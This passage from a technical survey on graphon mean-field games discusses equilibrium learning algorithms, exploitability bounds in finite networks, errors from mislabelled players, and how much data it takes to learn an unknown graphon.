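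If players respond to each other's actions, each round needs an inner calculation, because the aggregates depend on the current actions and the best actions depend on the current aggregates. Amini and colleagues assume that this feedback is weak enough for repeated substitution to converge. They use Schauder's fixed-point theorem to prove that the outer problem, which links the value functions to the population, has a solution, but the theorem gives no procedure for finding it.

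Changing the population and the policy only a little in each round can also stabilise the iteration. *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) does this in a game that also rewards players for randomising. A player who takes action u in state x receives an extra −η ln π_t(u | x), which makes a softmax policy optimal. After k rounds, the average policy and population are within order k^(−1/3) of the equilibrium of this modified game, up to a logarithmic factor and estimation errors. The proof still assumes that a full round of exact best replies is a contraction.

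The bonus also causes a bias. In the original game, the average gain from deviating at the modified equilibrium is at most ηT times the logarithm of the number of actions. With two actions, 50 stages and η = 1, the value used in the experiments, this bound is about 35. Players in the investment game could gain roughly that much if everyone acted at random, so the bound is not very informative there.

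Zhou and colleagues learn the equilibrium by simulating one player at a time, without a program that supplies best policies or population distributions. Their bound on the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like ε⁻⁴ ln²(1/ε), so it increases about 40,000-fold when the target error falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound assumes a contraction and applies to infinite-horizon games whose population distribution stays constant. Their theorem on finite networks applies to finite-horizon games and starts from an exact equilibrium, so it does not directly cover the learned policy.

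### What a low exploitability shows

Cui and Koeppl trained a policy for the investment game through simulated play. Its exploitability, the average amount a firm could gain by deviating in the limit game, is about 2, compared with more than 30 for random play. Investing once costs 2, so the average firm could gain about as much as it would save by avoiding one wasted investment in 50 stages. By Markov's inequality, firms at no more than a fifth of the labels could gain 10 or more.

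Limit exploitability measures only the solution error. A policy can have zero exploitability in the limit and still do badly in the finite game, as the limit equilibrium does in the six-state game where small imbalances grow.

In the investment game errors do not multiply, so we can bound the finite-population error directly. If a firm misjudges its neighbours' total quality, divided by N, by some amount, its profit changes by at most 2.7 times that amount. In a random network, the typical error in this quantity is at most about 4.5/√N. Over 50 stages, the average firm's gain from deviation is therefore at most about

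2 + 2 × 50 × 2.7 × 4.5/√N = 2 + 1,215/√N.

The bound is 3.2 for a million firms, so the policy is still close to optimal for the average firm. It is about 14 for 10,000 firms and about 124 for 100, the largest number simulated. We can therefore learn little about a network of 100 firms from the measured exploitability, although their true gains may be far below the bound.

Cui and Koeppl also tried to learn policies directly in the finite game with a standard multi-agent method. The method failed to converge, which they attribute to each player's surroundings changing as the others learn.

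### Players with the wrong labels

Cut-norm convergence holds only if the players are numbered suitably, but the labels have no meaning. Zhang and colleagues prove that if we rearrange the labels of the graphon and the policies in the same way, each player's distribution of states does not change. Problems arise when the policies and the players are labelled differently.

Suppose half the players form a core and the other half form a periphery. The link density is 0.9 within the core, 0.8 between the two groups and 0.2 within the periphery. Each player can buy protection for 0.25, and an unprotected player loses its exposure, as in the game of protection. In the only limit equilibrium, the core buys protection and the periphery does not. A core player without protection would have an exposure of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the price of protection, while a periphery player has an exposure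 of only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Swapping the labels of one core player and one peripheral player leaves the core player unprotected, with a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.25. The peripheral player takes protection and loses 0.25 instead of 0.1. Each could reduce its loss by 0.15 by switching actions, however large the population is.

If 10 per cent of each group have swapped labels, their choices also change everyone's exposure. A mislabelled core player could then gain 0.155 and a mislabelled peripheral player 0.12, while the other 90 per cent still have nothing to gain. Mislabelled players are therefore among the exceptions to the guarantee, and if their share of the population does not shrink as N grows, the guarantee never extends to nearly everyone.

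If all the labels are swapped, the whole core is unprotected. Core players have an exposure of 0.45 and could each gain 0.2 by buying protection. Peripheral players would not gain by dropping protection, because their exposure would then be 0.4. The average loss in the population doubles, from 0.175 to 0.35. The cut-norm distance between the network and the graphon stays at about 0.175 for every N with this numbering, whereas it tends to zero with the correct one.

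Small labelling errors matter less when the graphon is smooth. In the original game of protection, a player whose label is wrong by h loses at most 0.375h if the others have the right labels. One can also estimate labels in this game by counting links. A player with label α is linked to a share 1 − α/2 of the population, so a player with d neighbours has an estimated label of 2(1 − d/N). With 10,000 players, the typical error near the threshold is about 0.008, so a player loses at most about 0.003. Counting links does not work if different groups have the same number of links, as in a network of two equal camps where everyone is linked to everyone in the other camp.

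Someone who knows every link can avoid the labels and the graphon by solving the limit game with W_N in place of W. Each player receives a policy computed for its actual neighbours, so there are no row errors and no exceptional players. Only the random fluctuations, the deviator's own influence and the solution error remain. But this means solving N coupled control problems instead of about 100, and solving them again for every new network.

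### Learning an unknown graphon

Using the wrong graphon can leave players with an incentive to deviate, even if it has the right number of links. In the game of protection, the graphon 1 − xy has an average density of 0.75. Suppose a planner assumes that all players are alike and uses the constant graphon 0.75. In the resulting equilibrium, everyone stays unprotected with probability 5/12, so the predicted exposure is 0.3125. On the true network, exposure ranges from 0.417 at label 0 to 0.208 at label 1. For any large N, the average player could gain about 0.026 by deviating, and a player with label 1 could gain about 0.061.

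Zhang and colleagues study how to learn the graphon when nobody observes the links. A simulator runs the limit game and reveals the states, actions and rewards of n sampled players over L episodes. For each candidate graphon, the method estimates a player's aggregate as a weighted average of the other sampled players' states, then uses this estimate to predict the player's next state and reward. It chooses the graphon, rewards and transitions that together minimize the squared prediction error.

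The results depend on what is known about the sampled players' labels, which are their positions. The table gives the rates for finite sets of candidate models, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The prediction error is the excess over the true model's error. The last column gives how much data in each round of the learning algorithm is enough to come within ε of the modified equilibrium.

| Positions of the sampled players | Squared prediction error | Data for distance ε |
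|---|---|---|
| Known, evenly spaced | 1/(nL) + 1/√n | n of order ε⁻⁴, L of order ε⁻⁴ |
| Known, random | 1/√n | n of order ε⁻⁸ |
| Unknown, evenly spaced | 1/n + √(n/L) | n of order ε⁻⁴, L of order ε⁻¹² |

Halving the distance requires 16 times as many evenly spaced players, whether or not their positions are known. It also requires 16 times as many episodes if the positions are known, and 4,096 times as many if they are not. When positions are unknown, the method must search every possible order of the players, which is about 10¹⁵⁸ orders for 100 players. Zhang and colleagues analyse how much data this search needs but leave the amount of computation to future work.

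When positions are unknown, the data requirement in the last column also assumes that one knows which sampled player is closest to any given player. In all three cases, the candidates must include the true graphon, rewards and transitions, and the graphons must be Lipschitz. The data must also cover the states and actions that matter at equilibrium, and a full round of exact best replies must be a contraction.

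The experiments sampled 7 or 14 players, whose positions were known. In the epidemic and investment games, the learned models led to lower exploitability than constant graphons with densities from 0 to 1, even though the constant-graphon methods were given the true rewards and transitions. Sampling more players or more episodes reduced exploitability further. So few players were enough partly because the form of each graphon was known and only a few parameters had to be estimated. One of the graphons had two blocks, which violates the Lipschitz condition, so the method can also work where the theorem does not apply.

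Zhang and colleagues give rates for the distance to an equilibrium of the limit game with the bonus for randomising. To bound what a player in a finite network could gain by deviating, we must convert this distance into a difference in payoffs, then add the bias from the bonus, the labelling error and the finite-population error. They also prove that the equilibrium policy with the bonus is Lipschitz in the label, so assigning it to finitely many correctly labelled players adds an error of only order 1/N.
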